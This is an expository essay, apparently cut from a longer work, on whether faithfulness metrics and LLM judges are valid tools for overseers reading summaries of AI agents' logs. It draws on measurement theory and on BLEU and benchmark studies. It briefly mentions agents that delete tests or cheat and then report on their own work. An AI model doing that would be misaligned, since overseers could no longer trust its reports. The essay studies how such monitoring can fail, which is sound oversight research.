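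When a metric disagrees with a human rater, the rater may be wrong, because a measure can become more reliable than the criterion first used to validate it. People first judged temperature by touch, and they accepted the mercury thermometer partly because it agreed with touch. It then proved more consistent than touch (it gave nearly the same melting point for a material each time), and people now trust the thermometer when the two disagree.

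Faithfulness is easier to define than anxiety. Careful reading is a fully adequate criterion for a log as short as the billing example, but nobody has time to read a run of 13 million tokens that way. Since overseers would most like a metric for these long runs, the evidence for its validity has to come from shorter texts and from testing predictions. The score should fall if someone adds an invented sentence to a summary, or deletes the only line in the log that supports a true one. It should stay about the same if someone rewords the summary. Reviewers who check high-scoring summaries against the logs should find few mistakes.

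Cronbach and Meehl warn against expecting a single validity coefficient from such evidence. At best, the data give upper and lower limits. In one of their examples, a creativity test correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge, which by their definition has nothing to do with creativity, and 0.60 with a laboratory task that partly depends on creativity. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, so at least 16% of the variation in the creativity scores is irrelevant and, more tentatively, at least 36% is relevant. This puts the share that reflects creativity between 36% and 84%. According to Schimmack's *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, few psychologists estimate even such limits, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown.

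### Separating the property from the method

A score depends partly on the property being measured and partly on the method used to measure it. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) shows how strongly the method can affect the score. In one data set from 1934, schoolchildren rated each other's courtesy and honesty, and took word-association tests meant to measure the same traits. The classmates' ratings of courtesy correlated 0.74 with their ratings of honesty, but only 0.13 with the word-association scores for courtesy. The ratings seem to have reflected a general opinion of each child much more than either trait.

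Campbell and Fiske's remedy is to measure at least two properties by at least two methods and to compare all the correlations. Convergent evidence is agreement between different methods of measuring the same property. Discriminant evidence shows that a measure does not agree too closely with measures of other properties. For an LLM judge, one could collect ratings of faithfulness (*F*) and fluency (*L*) from the judge and from people, and check whether

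$$r(F_{\text{judge}}, F_{\text{human}}) > r(F_{\text{judge}}, L_{\text{judge}})$$

where *r* is the correlation across summaries. If the right-hand side is larger, the judge may be grading its overall impression of the text. Some correlation between the two properties is legitimate, because a good summariser may well write summaries that are both faithful and fluent.

The same reasoning separates validity from reliability, which is agreement between very similar methods. If two LLM judges built on the same model give the same rating, that is mostly evidence of reliability, because both could be making the same mistake.

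### Disagreements over what validity covers

Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) brings the various kinds of evidence together under one concept of validity, a judgement of how well evidence and theory support both the interpretation of a score and the actions people base on it. Messick names two main threats. The first is construct underrepresentation, where the measure leaves out part of the property, as when a metric compares a claim with one log line at a time and misses support spread over several. The second is construct-irrelevant variance, where something other than the property affects the score, as when a metric gives higher scores to summaries that copy the source's wording.

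Messick also counts the consequences of using a score as evidence about validity, but a bad consequence counts against an interpretation only if it results from one of those two faults. Suppose a team stops opening logs because the scores are high, and so misses a deleted test. This counts against reading the score as "safe to rely on", because the score leaves out something that reading requires, but not against reading it as "supported by the log".

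Cizek objects in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use* that the word "validity" now covers two incompatible concerns: what a score means and whether people should use it for a given purpose. The example of the deleted test gives this objection some support, since the two readings of one score need quite different evidence.

Denny Borsboom and colleagues disagree with Messick more fundamentally. In *The Concept of Validity* (2004), they hold that a test is valid for measuring a property if the property exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. Evidence and consequences matter for other reasons, but they are not part of validity. Suppose long summaries tend to contain more errors, and a metric simply gives long summaries lower scores. Its scores will partly agree with human labels, but a short false summary will score well. Messick would treat length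 as a rival explanation that researchers should look for and rule out, while Borsboom and colleagues would consider the metric invalid whether or not anyone had noticed the problem. In practice, either view would lead a researcher to vary how well a claim is supported, keep the summary's length fixed, and check whether the score changes.

Kane (1990), in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, feared that testers would collect whatever evidence was easiest to get, because the professional standards of the time gave them plenty of guidance on how to collect each kind of evidence but little on which kinds to collect. Kane proposed that testers start with an interpretive argument, which sets out every inference and assumption between the score and the decision. They then build a validity argument, which presents the evidence for those assumptions and concentrates on the most doubtful ones.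 *A contemporary approach to validity arguments*, a guide to Kane's framework, calls the final step, from score to decision, the most important.

Writing out the argument doesn't guarantee that it is complete. Messick discusses Kane's example of a test for assigning students to remedial algebra or to calculus. Kane examined seven assumptions but not the use of a total score, which lets a student make up for weakness in one algebra skill with strength in another. Averaging a summary's claim scores likewise lets high scores on some claims make up for low scores on others.

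### Four levels, from concept to number

Jacobs and Wallach applied these ideas to AI in *Measurement and Fairness* (2021). According to Caban's *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), they showed that fairness metrics routinely measure something other than their stated targets. *Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to generative AI in general. It adapts a four-level framework from political science, and the billing summary can illustrate each level.

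| Level | What it contains | For faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Background concept | The broad range of meanings people attach to a term | Being accurate, not misleading anyone, giving due weight to what matters |
| Systematised concept | An explicit definition that specifies what to measure | The record supports every claim, so that a careful reader could infer each one from it |
| Measurement instruments | The procedures that produce scores | A claim splitter, a checker with its prompt and threshold, and a rule for combining results |
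| Measurements | The scores themselves | 0.67 for the billing summary |

Meaning can be lost at each step down the table. The definition in the second row deliberately excludes omission, although most people would call a summary misleading if it left out the deleted test. That is an objection to the concept, so a better checker won't resolve it. Whether an added but true fact should count as an error is also a conceptual question, while whether the splitter finds three claims or four is an operational one. If a metric's developers define faithfulness by the strict rule but the metric reports the mean, the instrument doesn't match the definition, even if the checker never makes a mistake.

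Wallach and colleagues argue that machine-learning researchers often jump straight from the background concept to an instrument, which makes it hard to tell what they have measured. They say that testing an instrument on labelled data isn't enough because it covers only a very narrow part of validity. They recommend also checking whether the instrument seems reasonable, covers the concept, agrees and disagrees with other measures as it should, confirms known hypotheses, predicts outside events and has acceptable consequences. Researchers should repeat these checks whenever they use an instrument in a new context, and agents' logs are a new context for most faithfulness metrics.

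### Five conditions for a metric

Some years before, the summarisation researchers Gabriel, Celikyilmaz and colleagues (2020) had listed five conditions for a factuality metric in *GO FIGURE*. They use "factuality" to mean consistency with the source. The metric's scores should have known upper and lower limits (boundedness) and fall as errors increase (sensitivity). They should do so for different types of error (robustness) and in different domains (generality). They should also correlate with human judgements.

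Gabriel and colleagues tested ten metrics on 500 sources with human-written summaries from each of three collections, two of news articles and one of written conversations. They inserted one, two or three errors into the summaries. The untouched summary's score set the upper limit, and the score of a summary of unrelated text set the lower one.

Some metrics failed immediately, such as ROUGE-1, which here measured overlap with the source. On BBC articles, its score rose from 10.6 for correct summaries to 10.9 for summaries with three errors that didn't involve names or other entities. Other metrics seemed excellent, such as FEQA, which like QAGS generates questions from the summary. Its score fell from 27.9 to 15.8 as entity errors accumulated, and its correlation with the number of errors was −1.00.

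That figure is less impressive than it looks, because it comes from only three points, the average scores for one, two and three errors. Any steady decline across three points gives a correlation near −1. BERTScore also got −1.00, although its average fell only from 83.5 to 83.2.

The metrics did much worse on real mistakes. Gabriel and colleagues had a summarisation model write new summaries, then annotated the errors in 250 of its summaries of BBC articles. FEQA's correlation with the level of error was 0.04, and the best of the ten metrics, BERTScore, reached −0.17. Errors that researchers insert can expose a bad metric, but a metric that detects them may still miss the errors that models make.

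One of Gabriel and colleagues' theoretical expectations is that an empty summary should score about 0, but under the table's definition of faithfulness it should score 1. They evidently meant a broader concept that also requires the summary to contain something. This disagreement is easy to miss if both sides discuss only scores.

### Multiplying validity across stages

An agent's benchmark score usually passes through several stages before anyone reads it, and William Caban, who works at the software company Red Hat, asks how their faults combine. In Caban's model, $V_1$ describes how well the test tasks represent the ability of interest, $V_2$ how closely simulated users match real ones, and $V_3$ how well the grader agrees with an independent reference. Each runs from 0 to 1, and

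$$V_{\text{total}} \leq V_1 \times V_2 \times V_3$$

Stages with values of 0.70, 0.80 and 0.75 would leave at most their product, 0.42, though none of them looks terrible on its own. The same reasoning applies to two-stage summaries like Anthropic's, with a metric as the third stage.

Caban calls this a conceptual bound, not a theorem. The reasoning assumes that the stages fail independently and that each value is a ratio of signal to noise. But the three values are different kinds of quantity (a distance between two distributions, an agreement coefficient for success rates and a chance-corrected measure of agreement between raters), and Caban offers no proof that their product measures overall validity. Multiplication also doesn't always give an upper limit. If each of two stages independently spoils 20% of cases, 64% survive both. If both spoil the same 20%, 80% survive. Caban maintains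 that the limit holds even when stages share biases, but the 80% here exceeds the 64% that multiplication gives. It is safer to conclude that several moderate faults can add up to a serious one.

Caban also could not calculate the product for any of the benchmarks in the paper, because $V_3$ was either undefined or unpublished. Several benchmarks grade by a fixed rule, which always gives the same answer the same grade but may still be wrong. For example, a rule that looks for the word "Paris" will accept "Paris is not the capital; Madrid is".

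Caban also surveyed 55 papers on evaluating agents and related topics, published between 2022 and 2026, to see how they reported agreement between raters. Of these, 26 gave no statistic that corrects for chance. Caban judged that 44 of the 55 (80%) used an unsuitable statistic, reported one incompletely or gave none. The count of 26 is more reliable than the 80% figure because, when three language models coded the same papers, the four raters agreed closely on which statistic a paper had used (0.83 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). They agreed less on whether the statistic was appropriate (0.54), and their versions of the 80% figure ranged from 61% to 84%. Caban chose the papers partly to illustrate known problems, so neither result is an estimate for the whole field.

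In the survey, Caban asked the three models to quote the sentence behind each of their codes, and a script then searched for the quotations. Between 8% and 10% of them were not in the paper. An LLM judge that quotes a log line as evidence may need the same check.

### From a high score to reliance

The argument from "this summary scored high" to "the overseer may rely on it" has seven premises when written out using Kane's method, and each needs its own evidence.

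1. *The metric's agreement with people on benchmarks carries over to single summaries.* Researchers often report how well a metric ranks summarisers, or how it does on average over a dataset, while the overseer has one summary to judge. The most useful evidence would be how often careful readers find an unsupported claim in summaries that scored above the overseer's threshold. The sample should contain about as many unfaithful summaries as real use does.

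2. *The human labels behind that agreement are sound.* This depends on whether the annotators read the whole source, how far they agreed beyond chance, and who turns out to be right when experts re-examine the cases where label and metric differ.

3. *The score responds to support and not to wording.* Controlled edits can test this. In the billing log, one could change "0 failed" in line 7 to "1 failed" and leave the summary alone, which should lower the score. Rewording the summary without changing its meaning should not.

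4. *The score keeps its meaning when developers train or select summarisers by it.* Cronbach and Meehl describe a parallel in coaching for mental tests. If coaching improves pupils' schoolwork along with their scores, the test may still measure intellectual functioning, but if only the scores improve, it measures it poorly. Here one would train a summariser to raise its score and have people who don't know the scores count the unsupported claims before and after.

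5. *The score works on long technical records.* Evidence from news articles of a few hundred words says little about this. Researchers would need labelled summaries of real logs, with their code, commands and error messages, and would have to report accuracy separately for different lengths. They should also include claims whose support lies in widely separated parts of the log.

6. *The score works on agents' reports about their own work.* To test a metric on such reports, someone has to check them claim by claim against the logs, and the sample must include runs in which the agent failed or cheated. A metric that does well on honest accounts of successful work has not yet faced the hard cases.

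7. *Support for what the summary says is enough for the decision.* No study of the metric alone can establish this. One would give some reviewers the summary and others the full record, and compare what they decide. In the billing example, line 6 could change the engineer's decision.

The conclusion depends on every premise that applies to a given case. If each of the seven had a 90% chance of being true and they were independent, the chance that all of them held would be $0.9^7$, or about 48%. They probably aren't independent, since a metric that relies on wording may well perform poorly on logs too. Without assumptions about how they are related, the chance could be anything from 30% to 90%.

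Some uses need fewer premises. A separate monitor's summary is not an agent's report on itself, and if nobody trains or selects summarisers by the score, the fourth premise is unnecessary. An overseer who uses low scores to decide which summaries to check first, and still opens a random sample of the others, depends on the metric much less than one who stops reading logs when the scores are high. Cronbach and Meehl recommended a similarly modest role for tests not yet validated, which could suggest something about a person that other evidence would then have to confirm.

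## What a correlation with human ratings shows

Developers usually defend a metric by showing that its scores correlate with human ratings. BLEU, the word-overlap score for machine translation, won acceptance this way in 2002, and researchers have re-examined the evidence since. Most of the problems they found are in how people tested BLEU. These problems are relevant here, even though BLEU doesn't measure faithfulness, because people test faithfulness metrics the same way.

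### The original evidence for BLEU

Kishore Papineni and colleagues designed BLEU and offered it to developers as a quick way to "weed out bad ideas from good ideas". They showed that it ranked five Chinese-to-English systems much as human judges did, and that its scores distinguished human translations from machine ones. In *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research*, Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn reported that by 2006 conference papers routinely claimed better translation based on a higher BLEU score, without showing any example translations.

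Most of the evidence takes the form of a correlation coefficient. Suppose system *i* has an average metric score $x_i$ and an average human rating $y_i$. Pearson's *r* measures how close the points come to a straight line:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2 \,\sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2}}$$

It is 1 if the points lie exactly on a rising line, −1 if they lie on a falling one, and near 0 if there is no linear relation. Kendall's τ ignores distances and looks only at the order within each pair of systems:

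$$\tau = \frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+T)(P+Q+U)}}$$

*P* is the number of pairs that the metric and the human raters put in the same order, and *Q* is the number they put in opposite orders. *T* is the number of pairs tied only on the metric, and *U* is the number tied only in the human ratings. Without ties, a τ of 0.6 means the metric and the raters order 80% of pairs the same way. Some studies instead use Spearman's ρ, which is Pearson's *r* calculated from ranks.

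### Counterexamples from 2006

Callison-Burch and colleagues first argued that BLEU can give similar scores to translations that human judges would not rate equally. BLEU takes account of word order only by rewarding longer matching sequences, so one can cut a translation wherever two neighbouring words don't match a reference as a pair, then shuffle the pieces without losing any matches. Their example, 18 words long counting punctuation, falls into eight pieces, which allows 8! = 40,320 orderings with a similar score, including one that begins "which will he was, when taken Appeared calm".

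Real systems don't deliberately produce scrambled text like this, so cases from actual evaluations are stronger evidence against BLEU. When the US standards agency NIST compared seven Arabic-to-English entries in 2005, the entry that human judges rated highest ranked sixth by BLEU. The squared correlation between BLEU and the judges' ratings of adequacy, which is how much of the original meaning a translation conveys, was 0.14 with this entry and 0.87 without it.

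The entry was unusual because English speakers had chosen among machine translations of each phrase and then edited the result. The other six were statistical systems of the same type, trained on the same data, and most of their developers had tuned them to maximise BLEU. One sentence illustrates what BLEU failed to measure. The reference said that an Iranian official would boycott a conference. The edited entry said that he "will not attend", while a system that BLEU ranked second produced a garbled sentence about his "statements to the conference". Both had roughly the same number of word sequences in common with the reference, but the judges gave the edited sentence 5 and 4 out of 5 for adequacy and the garbled one 3 and 2.

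Callison-Burch and colleagues then ran their own test with Systran, a translator built from hand-written rules. They weakened a statistical system by training it on one sixty-fourth of the available data, which brought its BLEU score down to just above Systran's. Three judges rated 300 sentences from each system, and their ratings showed that BLEU had greatly underestimated Systran.

"Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research" (2006) describes BLEU as suitable for tracking changes to one system and for comparing systems that work in similar ways, but not for comparing systems with radically different strategies. The same caution applies to a faithfulness metric validated on one generation of summarisers and then used on the next.

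### A review of 284 correlations

Counterexamples can't show how often a metric fails. For *A Structured Review of the Validity of BLEU* (2018), Reiter therefore searched a large archive of language-technology papers by fixed criteria and found 34 that reported a total of 284 correlations between BLEU and human evaluations.

Reiter treated BLEU like a surrogate endpoint in medicine. Surrogate endpoints are measurements, such as viral load, that stand in for what patients care about, which is a longer or healthier life. Reiter judged the correlations using bands based on the criteria of a German institute that assesses medical treatments. A correlation of at least 0.85 counted as high, 0.70 to 0.85 as medium and 0 to 0.70 as low. The institute generally accepts a surrogate only if reliable studies put it in the medium or high band.

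BLEU's correlations mostly reached those bands only when it was used to compare whole machine-translation systems. They were poor for individual translated texts. In natural language generation, where a system writes text from data or other input, they were poor for both whole systems and individual texts. Reiter concluded that the evidence supported using BLEU for diagnostic work during the development of translation systems, as its designers had intended, but not outside translation, for judging individual texts, or as the main evidence for a scientific claim.

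Even for the supported use, the correlation varied widely. WMT, an annual machine-translation conference, compares metrics with human ratings. For news translated from English into German, BLEU's correlation was −0.43 in 2009, 0.83 in 2013, 0.22 in 2014 and 0.78 in 2016, although the languages and type of text stayed the same. A correlation that can change this much between years is weak evidence about an unfamiliar setting, and an overseer's logs differ from news articles more than the news differs from year to year.

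Reiter also looked for studies that compared BLEU scores with how well the texts served their readers, such as whether readers could do a task with them. Only one of the 34 papers did this for whole systems, and all its correlations were low or negative. None of the papers measured effects on real users. The outcome that matters to an overseer, as longer life does to a patient, is a correct decision about what the agent did, and a human rating of a summary is itself a surrogate for that outcome.

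### How one poor system can create a correlation

Part of the variation arises because a single outlying system can greatly change the correlation. Suppose five systems have human scores of 70, 71, 72, 73 and 74, and metric scores of 31, 33, 30, 32 and 31. The metric doesn't help rank them, and Pearson's *r* is about −0.14. Adding one very poor system, with a human score of 40 and a metric score of 10, raises the correlation across all six to about 0.99, although the metric still doesn't help rank the original five.

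Kendall's τ is less inflated by the poor system because it doesn't count how far that system is from the others. It still rises from −0.11 to 0.28 because the metric correctly orders five new pairs that anybody could have ordered.

A few very poor systems can inflate a metric's correlation with human ratings. *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) re-examined the 2019 WMT results, where 22 systems had translated from English into German and two were much worse than the rest. The metric YiSi-2 compares a translation with its source, without a reference, as faithfulness metrics do. Its correlation with human ratings was 0.92 for all 22 systems and −0.01 without the two outliers. BLEU's fell from 0.97 to 0.81. For English to Kazakh, BLEU's correlation fell from 0.85 to 0.58 when two of the 11 systems were removed.

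Mathur and colleagues identified outliers from the human scores alone. For each system with human score *s* they calculated

$$z = \frac{s-\text{median}(s)}{1.483 \times \text{median}\left(|s-\text{median}(s)|\right)}$$

and removed systems for which *z* was above 2.5 or below −2.5. In the invented example, the poor system's *z* is about −14 and no other system's exceeds 1.2 in size. The usual method, which measures distance from the mean in standard deviations, would have put the poor system at only about −2 and kept it, because an extreme value also shifts the mean and inflates the standard deviation.

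Removing outliers can also raise the correlation. In Gujarati to English, most metrics had scored an outlier too high, and BLEU's correlation rose from 0.83 to 0.97 without it. Mathur and colleagues therefore advise against reporting only the correlation without outliers. Leaving out the edited Arabic entry of 2005 likewise makes BLEU look excellent by discarding the case that BLEU got wrong. For oversight, an unusual summariser may be the one that needs checking, so it makes sense to report the correlation with and without outliers and look at the plotted points.

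One study compared differences in BLEU score with differences in human ratings across 1,362 pairs of systems. Among pairs with a statistically significant BLEU difference of up to 3 points, more than half showed no significant difference in human ratings. The same was true of about a quarter of pairs with a BLEU difference of 3 to 5 points. Papers at the time typically reported gains of 1 or 2 points.

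Agreement between metrics offers limited reassurance, because they can make the same mistakes. Mathur and colleagues compared five metrics, including BLEU, a character-based score and a trained neural network, and found that more than half of each metric's wrong decisions were shared by the other four. An overseer who accepts a summary because several metrics all score it highly may be counting the same evidence several times.

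### Changing the reference and the task

BLEU compares a translation with a human reference, so its agreement with raters also depends on the reference. Human translators often keep the source's word order and sentence structure, which produces slightly unnatural text known as translationese. In *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent*, Freitag, Grangier and Caswell (2020) suspected that such references favour systems that translate in the same way. They asked linguists to paraphrase the existing German references as much as possible without changing the meaning.

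Using the paraphrases as references raised Kendall's τ between BLEU and human ratings of the 22 English–German systems from 0.72 to 0.79, and from 0.75 to 0.91 on the previous year's data. Yet raters had scored the 2019 paraphrases slightly lower for adequacy than the original references, 81.8 against 85.3 out of 100, so the lower-rated references were more useful for scoring systems with BLEU.

The clearest case involved three systems, two of which used techniques known to make translations more natural.

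| System | Human rating | BLEU, standard reference | BLEU, paraphrased reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on paired texts | 84.5 | 39.4 | 12.5 |
| With automatic post-editing | 86.1 | 34.6 | 12.7 |
| With extra German text, translated back | 87.8 | 37.9 | 12.9 |

BLEU ranked the worst system first when it used the standard reference and ranked all three correctly when it used the paraphrase, although the differences of 0.2 points are small and there were only three systems. Freitag and colleagues wondered whether researchers had discarded good techniques in earlier years because the techniques didn't raise BLEU scores. A faithfulness metric that needs no reference avoids this bias, but its developers still choose it by comparing it with human labels, which can have their own biases.

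Researchers have also used BLEU for tasks it wasn't designed for, such as text simplification, which rewrites a sentence in plainer language and often splits it in two. In *BLEU is Not Suitable for the Evaluation of Text Simplification*, Sulem, Abend and Rappoport (2018) used Spearman's correlation to compare BLEU with human ratings of 70 sentences from each system.

BLEU tended to give simpler text lower scores. Across seven sets of outputs without any sentence splitting, its correlation with simplicity was −0.81 using one reference and −0.59 using eight. Adding versions that people had split by hand changed these figures to −0.60 and −0.42. A system that returned every sentence unchanged scored 94.63 out of 100 against eight references. The hand-split sentences scored 73.03, though raters thought they preserved the meaning nearly as well (4.70 out of 5, compared with 5.00 for the unchanged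 text).

With one reference, BLEU's correlation with preservation of meaning was 1.00 across the seven sets. It dropped to 0.08 when Sulem and colleagues added the hand-split versions. They suspected that BLEU was mainly measuring how little a system had changed the text. Among systems that made few structural changes, those that changed less also preserved meaning better, so a correlation calculated on those systems alone could not have shown which of the two BLEU was measuring. Here, unlike in the Kazakh and German cases, the test set was misleading because its systems were too similar in kind.

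### Ranking summarisers and ranking summaries

All the correlations so far, apart from Reiter's figures for individual texts, compare averages for whole systems. Studies of summarisation distinguish two levels. Let $x_{ij}$ be the metric's score for the summary that summariser *i* wrote of document *j*, and $z_{ij}$ its human rating. With *M* documents, the system-level correlation is

$$r_{\text{sys}} = \text{corr}_i\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_j x_{ij},\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_j z_{ij}\right)$$

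It averages each summariser's scores first and then correlates the averages. The summary-level correlation works the other way round:

$$r_{\text{sum}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_j \text{corr}_i\left(x_{ij},\, z_{ij}\right)$$

A summary-level correlation is calculated between metric scores and human ratings for the different summaries of one document, then averaged over documents. A system-level correlation is calculated after averaging each summariser's scores and ratings over all documents. *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics using Resampling Methods* (2021), by Deutsch, Dror and Roth, defines both. *Extractive is not Faithful* (2022) reports both for metrics that detect unfaithful summaries, using 16 summarisers and 100 documents.

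A metric can do very well at the system level and badly at the summary level, because averaging reduces random error. Suppose summarisers differ in true quality with a standard deviation of 1, and the metric's score for each summary is the summariser's quality plus a random error with a standard deviation of 5. For single summaries, the correlation between score and quality is $1/\sqrt{1+25}$, or about 0.20. Averaging over 100 documents cuts the standard deviation of the error to 0.5, and the correlation rises to $1/\sqrt{1+0.25}$, or about 0.89. Someone who saw only the system-level figure would think the metric was excellent, even though its score for any one summary is mostly noise.

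Averaging over more summaries can make a metric's scores much more stable. In *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022) scored news summarisers on all 11,490 test articles instead of only the 100 with human ratings. The variance of the average scores fell by about 99%, and the metrics' rankings of the summarisers hardly changed when they resampled the articles. But averaging only removes errors that differ from summary to summary, so scoring more sentences would not have removed BLEU's bias against Systran.

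Deutsch and colleagues found that system-level correlations also overstate a metric's reliability because most pairs of summarisers in the test sets were easy to tell apart. They recalculated Kendall's τ on two collections of rated summaries, using only pairs with similar scores. Papers claimed an average improvement of 0.5 ROUGE-1 points on this data.

| Metric and collection | All pairs | Close pairs only |
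|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1, SummEval | 0.45 | 0.08 |
| ROUGE-1, REALSumm | 0.73 | 0.00 |
| BERTScore, SummEval | 0.77 | 0.42 |

Close pairs are those at most 0.5 points apart for ROUGE-1, and the closest fifth of pairs for BERTScore. On its close pairs, ROUGE-1 agreed with human raters about as often as random guessing would.

These estimates are rough. SummEval's 16 summarisers form 120 pairs, so the closest fifth is only 24 pairs. The human rankings were also unstable when the researchers resampled the articles. For ROUGE-2 on SummEval, the 95% confidence interval for the ordinary system-level correlation ran from −0.09 to 0.84, so the metric could be useless or very good. The ratings measured how well a summary covered the important content, not whether the source supported it. The lesson about easy pairs still applies to faithfulness metrics, because any metric will look better if the test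 includes summarisers of very uneven quality.

### Learned metrics and LLM judges

Newer metrics should agree with human ratings more closely than BLEU, which is twenty years old and counts matching words. Learned metrics such as COMET are neural networks trained on human ratings of earlier translations, and LLM judges can use the source as well as the translation.

Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, tested this on 16 language pairs, with about 20 translation systems for each. At the system level they measured how closely a metric's statistical conclusions about each pair of systems matched those from human ratings. At the level of segments, which were often as long as a paragraph, they took pairs of translations of the same text and counted how often the metric and the raters agreed on which was better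 or on a tie. On both measures 1 is perfect. These are results for the 14 language pairs that had human references:

| Metric | Method | System level | Segment level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | LLM judge without a reference | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| TASER-Ref | Reasoning model with a reference | 0.846 | 0.549 |
| Claude 4 | LLM judge without a reference | 0.833 | 0.352 |
| YiSi-1 | Similarity in meaning to a reference | 0.791 | 0.558 |
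| BLEU | Words shared with a reference | 0.770 | 0.543 |
| COMET-22 | Trained on human ratings | 0.709 | 0.539 |
| Sentinel-cand | Control that sees only the translation | 0.572 | 0.494 |

The reply is right about ranking systems, at least for the strongest LLM judges, which came out clearly ahead of BLEU. For single segments the order is different. YiSi-1, which dates from 2019, came first, and BLEU beat both general-purpose judges. (The two columns use different measures, so a fall from 0.849 to 0.489 means little by itself. What can be compared is the order of the metrics within each column.)

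The last row casts the most doubt on the judges, because Sentinel-cand scored slightly higher than GPT-4.1 at the segment level without seeing the source or a reference. It therefore cannot detect a mistranslation by comparison. Lavie and colleagues included it to expose tests that a metric could pass by exploiting irrelevant clues.

Ties may be part of the explanation. A judge that gives many translations the same round number produces ties, and the segment-level measure penalises them where the raters saw a difference. Lavie and colleagues were surprised by how well the older metrics did, because they had done less well in recent years. They suggested harder and longer source texts, fewer segments per language pair and a wider range of languages as possible reasons, but had no firm explanation.

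The selection of systems also affected the results. Some of the translation systems had been optimised against automatic metrics. When the organisers recalculated the system-level results for a selection that excluded them, COMET-22's result rose from 0.709 to 0.770, while TASER-Ref's barely changed.

GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 date from 2025, and stronger models have replaced them, so current judges may do better on single segments. A better system-level result would not be enough to show that they do. An overseer also cannot use YiSi-1 or BLEU, because both need a reference. On the two language pairs without references, the best segment-level score was 0.528, and GPT-4.1 scored 0.496, again almost the same as the control's 0.492. One main focus of WMT's next round is judging quality in the context of a document or a long passage (WMT, 2026), which is closer to an overseer's task than judging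 isolated sentences.

### Judging one summary at a time

System-level evidence can help a team choose which model will write its summaries. If a metric has ranked similar summarisers correctly before, and the candidates' scores are well apart, the higher-scoring one is probably better. After that choice, the team reads summaries from only one summariser. The metric then has to distinguish that summariser's better summaries from its worse ones, without the differences between summarisers that produced most of the correlation.

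A high summary-level correlation would be better evidence, but it still measures how well a metric orders several summaries of the same source. An overseer usually has one summary of one log and has to accept it or open the log. Suppose a metric scores three summaries of log A at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and three summaries of log B at 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. In each set the summaries contain zero, one and two unsupported claims, in that order. The metric ranks both sets perfectly, so its summary-level correlation is as high as possible. Yet a threshold of 0.65 would accept the summary of log A with two unsupported claims and reject the summary of log B with none. This could easily happen if log B were longer, or full of error messages that the metric handles badly.

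Correlating scores with human ratings across all summaries of all logs would catch this problem, but even a respectable correlation leaves many mistakes. If scores and ratings both follow a bell curve and their correlation is 0.5, about 16% of the tenth of summaries that people rated worst will score above the median. At a correlation of 0.7, about 5% still will. If developers have tuned their summariser to avoid obvious errors, the remaining bad summaries may be harder to detect than this calculation assumes.

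To decide whether to accept a summary or open its source, the overseer needs the metric's error rates on faithful and on unfaithful summaries at a fixed threshold. To estimate those rates, someone has to label individual summaries as faithful or unfaithful, and the estimates can only be as good as the labels.

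## Faithfulness benchmarks and the human labels behind them

Researchers measure how often a faithfulness metric misjudges individual texts by running it on a benchmark, a collection of texts that people have labelled as supported or unsupported by a source. Work published in 2026 suggests that some widely used labels are more lenient than the strict rule they are meant to follow.

### AggreFact and LLM-AggreFact

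AggreFact (2023) pools older collections of labelled news summaries. Tamber, Bao and colleagues point out in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) that most of these summaries come from models that predate ChatGPT, and that these models' mistakes may be easier to spot than those of newer ones.

Some of the original annotators marked every wrong phrase, while others scored the whole summary from 1 to 5. *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) lists the rules that turned these annotations into a single yes-or-no label. A summary from the SummEval collection counts as faithful only if every annotator gave it 5 for consistency, while one from the FRANK collection counts as faithful if most annotators found no error. If one annotator in three noticed a mistake, the summary would be labelled unfaithful in SummEval but faithful in FRANK.

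LLM-AggreFact combines eleven datasets, including two from AggreFact, and also covers summaries of meetings and interviews, long answers to questions, and Wikipedia statements with their citations. Each item has a document, a claim and a label for whether the document supports the claim. Expert annotators labelled all of the datasets, according to LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*. The test set has 29,320 claims, 16,371 of them from RAGTruth. None of the eleven datasets contains agents' logs, and labels for coding agents' reports come from separate studies.

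The leaderboard ranks metrics by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of supported claims a metric accepts and the share of unsupported claims it rejects. Plain accuracy would be misleading on a set like AggreFact-CNN, the part of LLM-AggreFact drawn from CNN and Daily Mail articles, because it has 501 supported items and only 57 unsupported ones. A metric that accepted everything would be right 90% of the time but have a balanced accuracy of 50%. The leaderboard calculates balanced accuracy for each of the eleven datasets and then averages the results, so the smallest dataset, with 358 claims, counts as much as larger ones such as RAGTruth.

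### Scores in late 2026

On 15 November 2026, the best published average on the leaderboard was 79.5%. In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) compare the leaders with their own system, which their company sells.

| System | Developer | Average of 11 datasets | AggreFact-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| GauntletScore | Genstrata | 79.5 | 76.5 |
| nimble-v4-max | Bespoke Labs | 79.5 | 67.6 |
| Clef | Cloudflare | 79.0 | 67.3 |
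| Decider v1.2 | Perplexity | 78.7 | 65.5 |
| Jev 1.13.0 | TypeSafe | 78.7 | 67.2 |
| d1-ultra | Liquid AI | 78.5 | 63.9 |

The lower five are decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. GauntletScore splits a claim into parts and queries two commercial decision models about them. For about four in five claims, it also uses a general-purpose frontier model. Hobbs and Hinson don't name the three models. The order of the table means little, since the 95% confidence interval for GauntletScore runs from 78.5 to 80.5. The labels are also public, so any of these models may have been trained on them.

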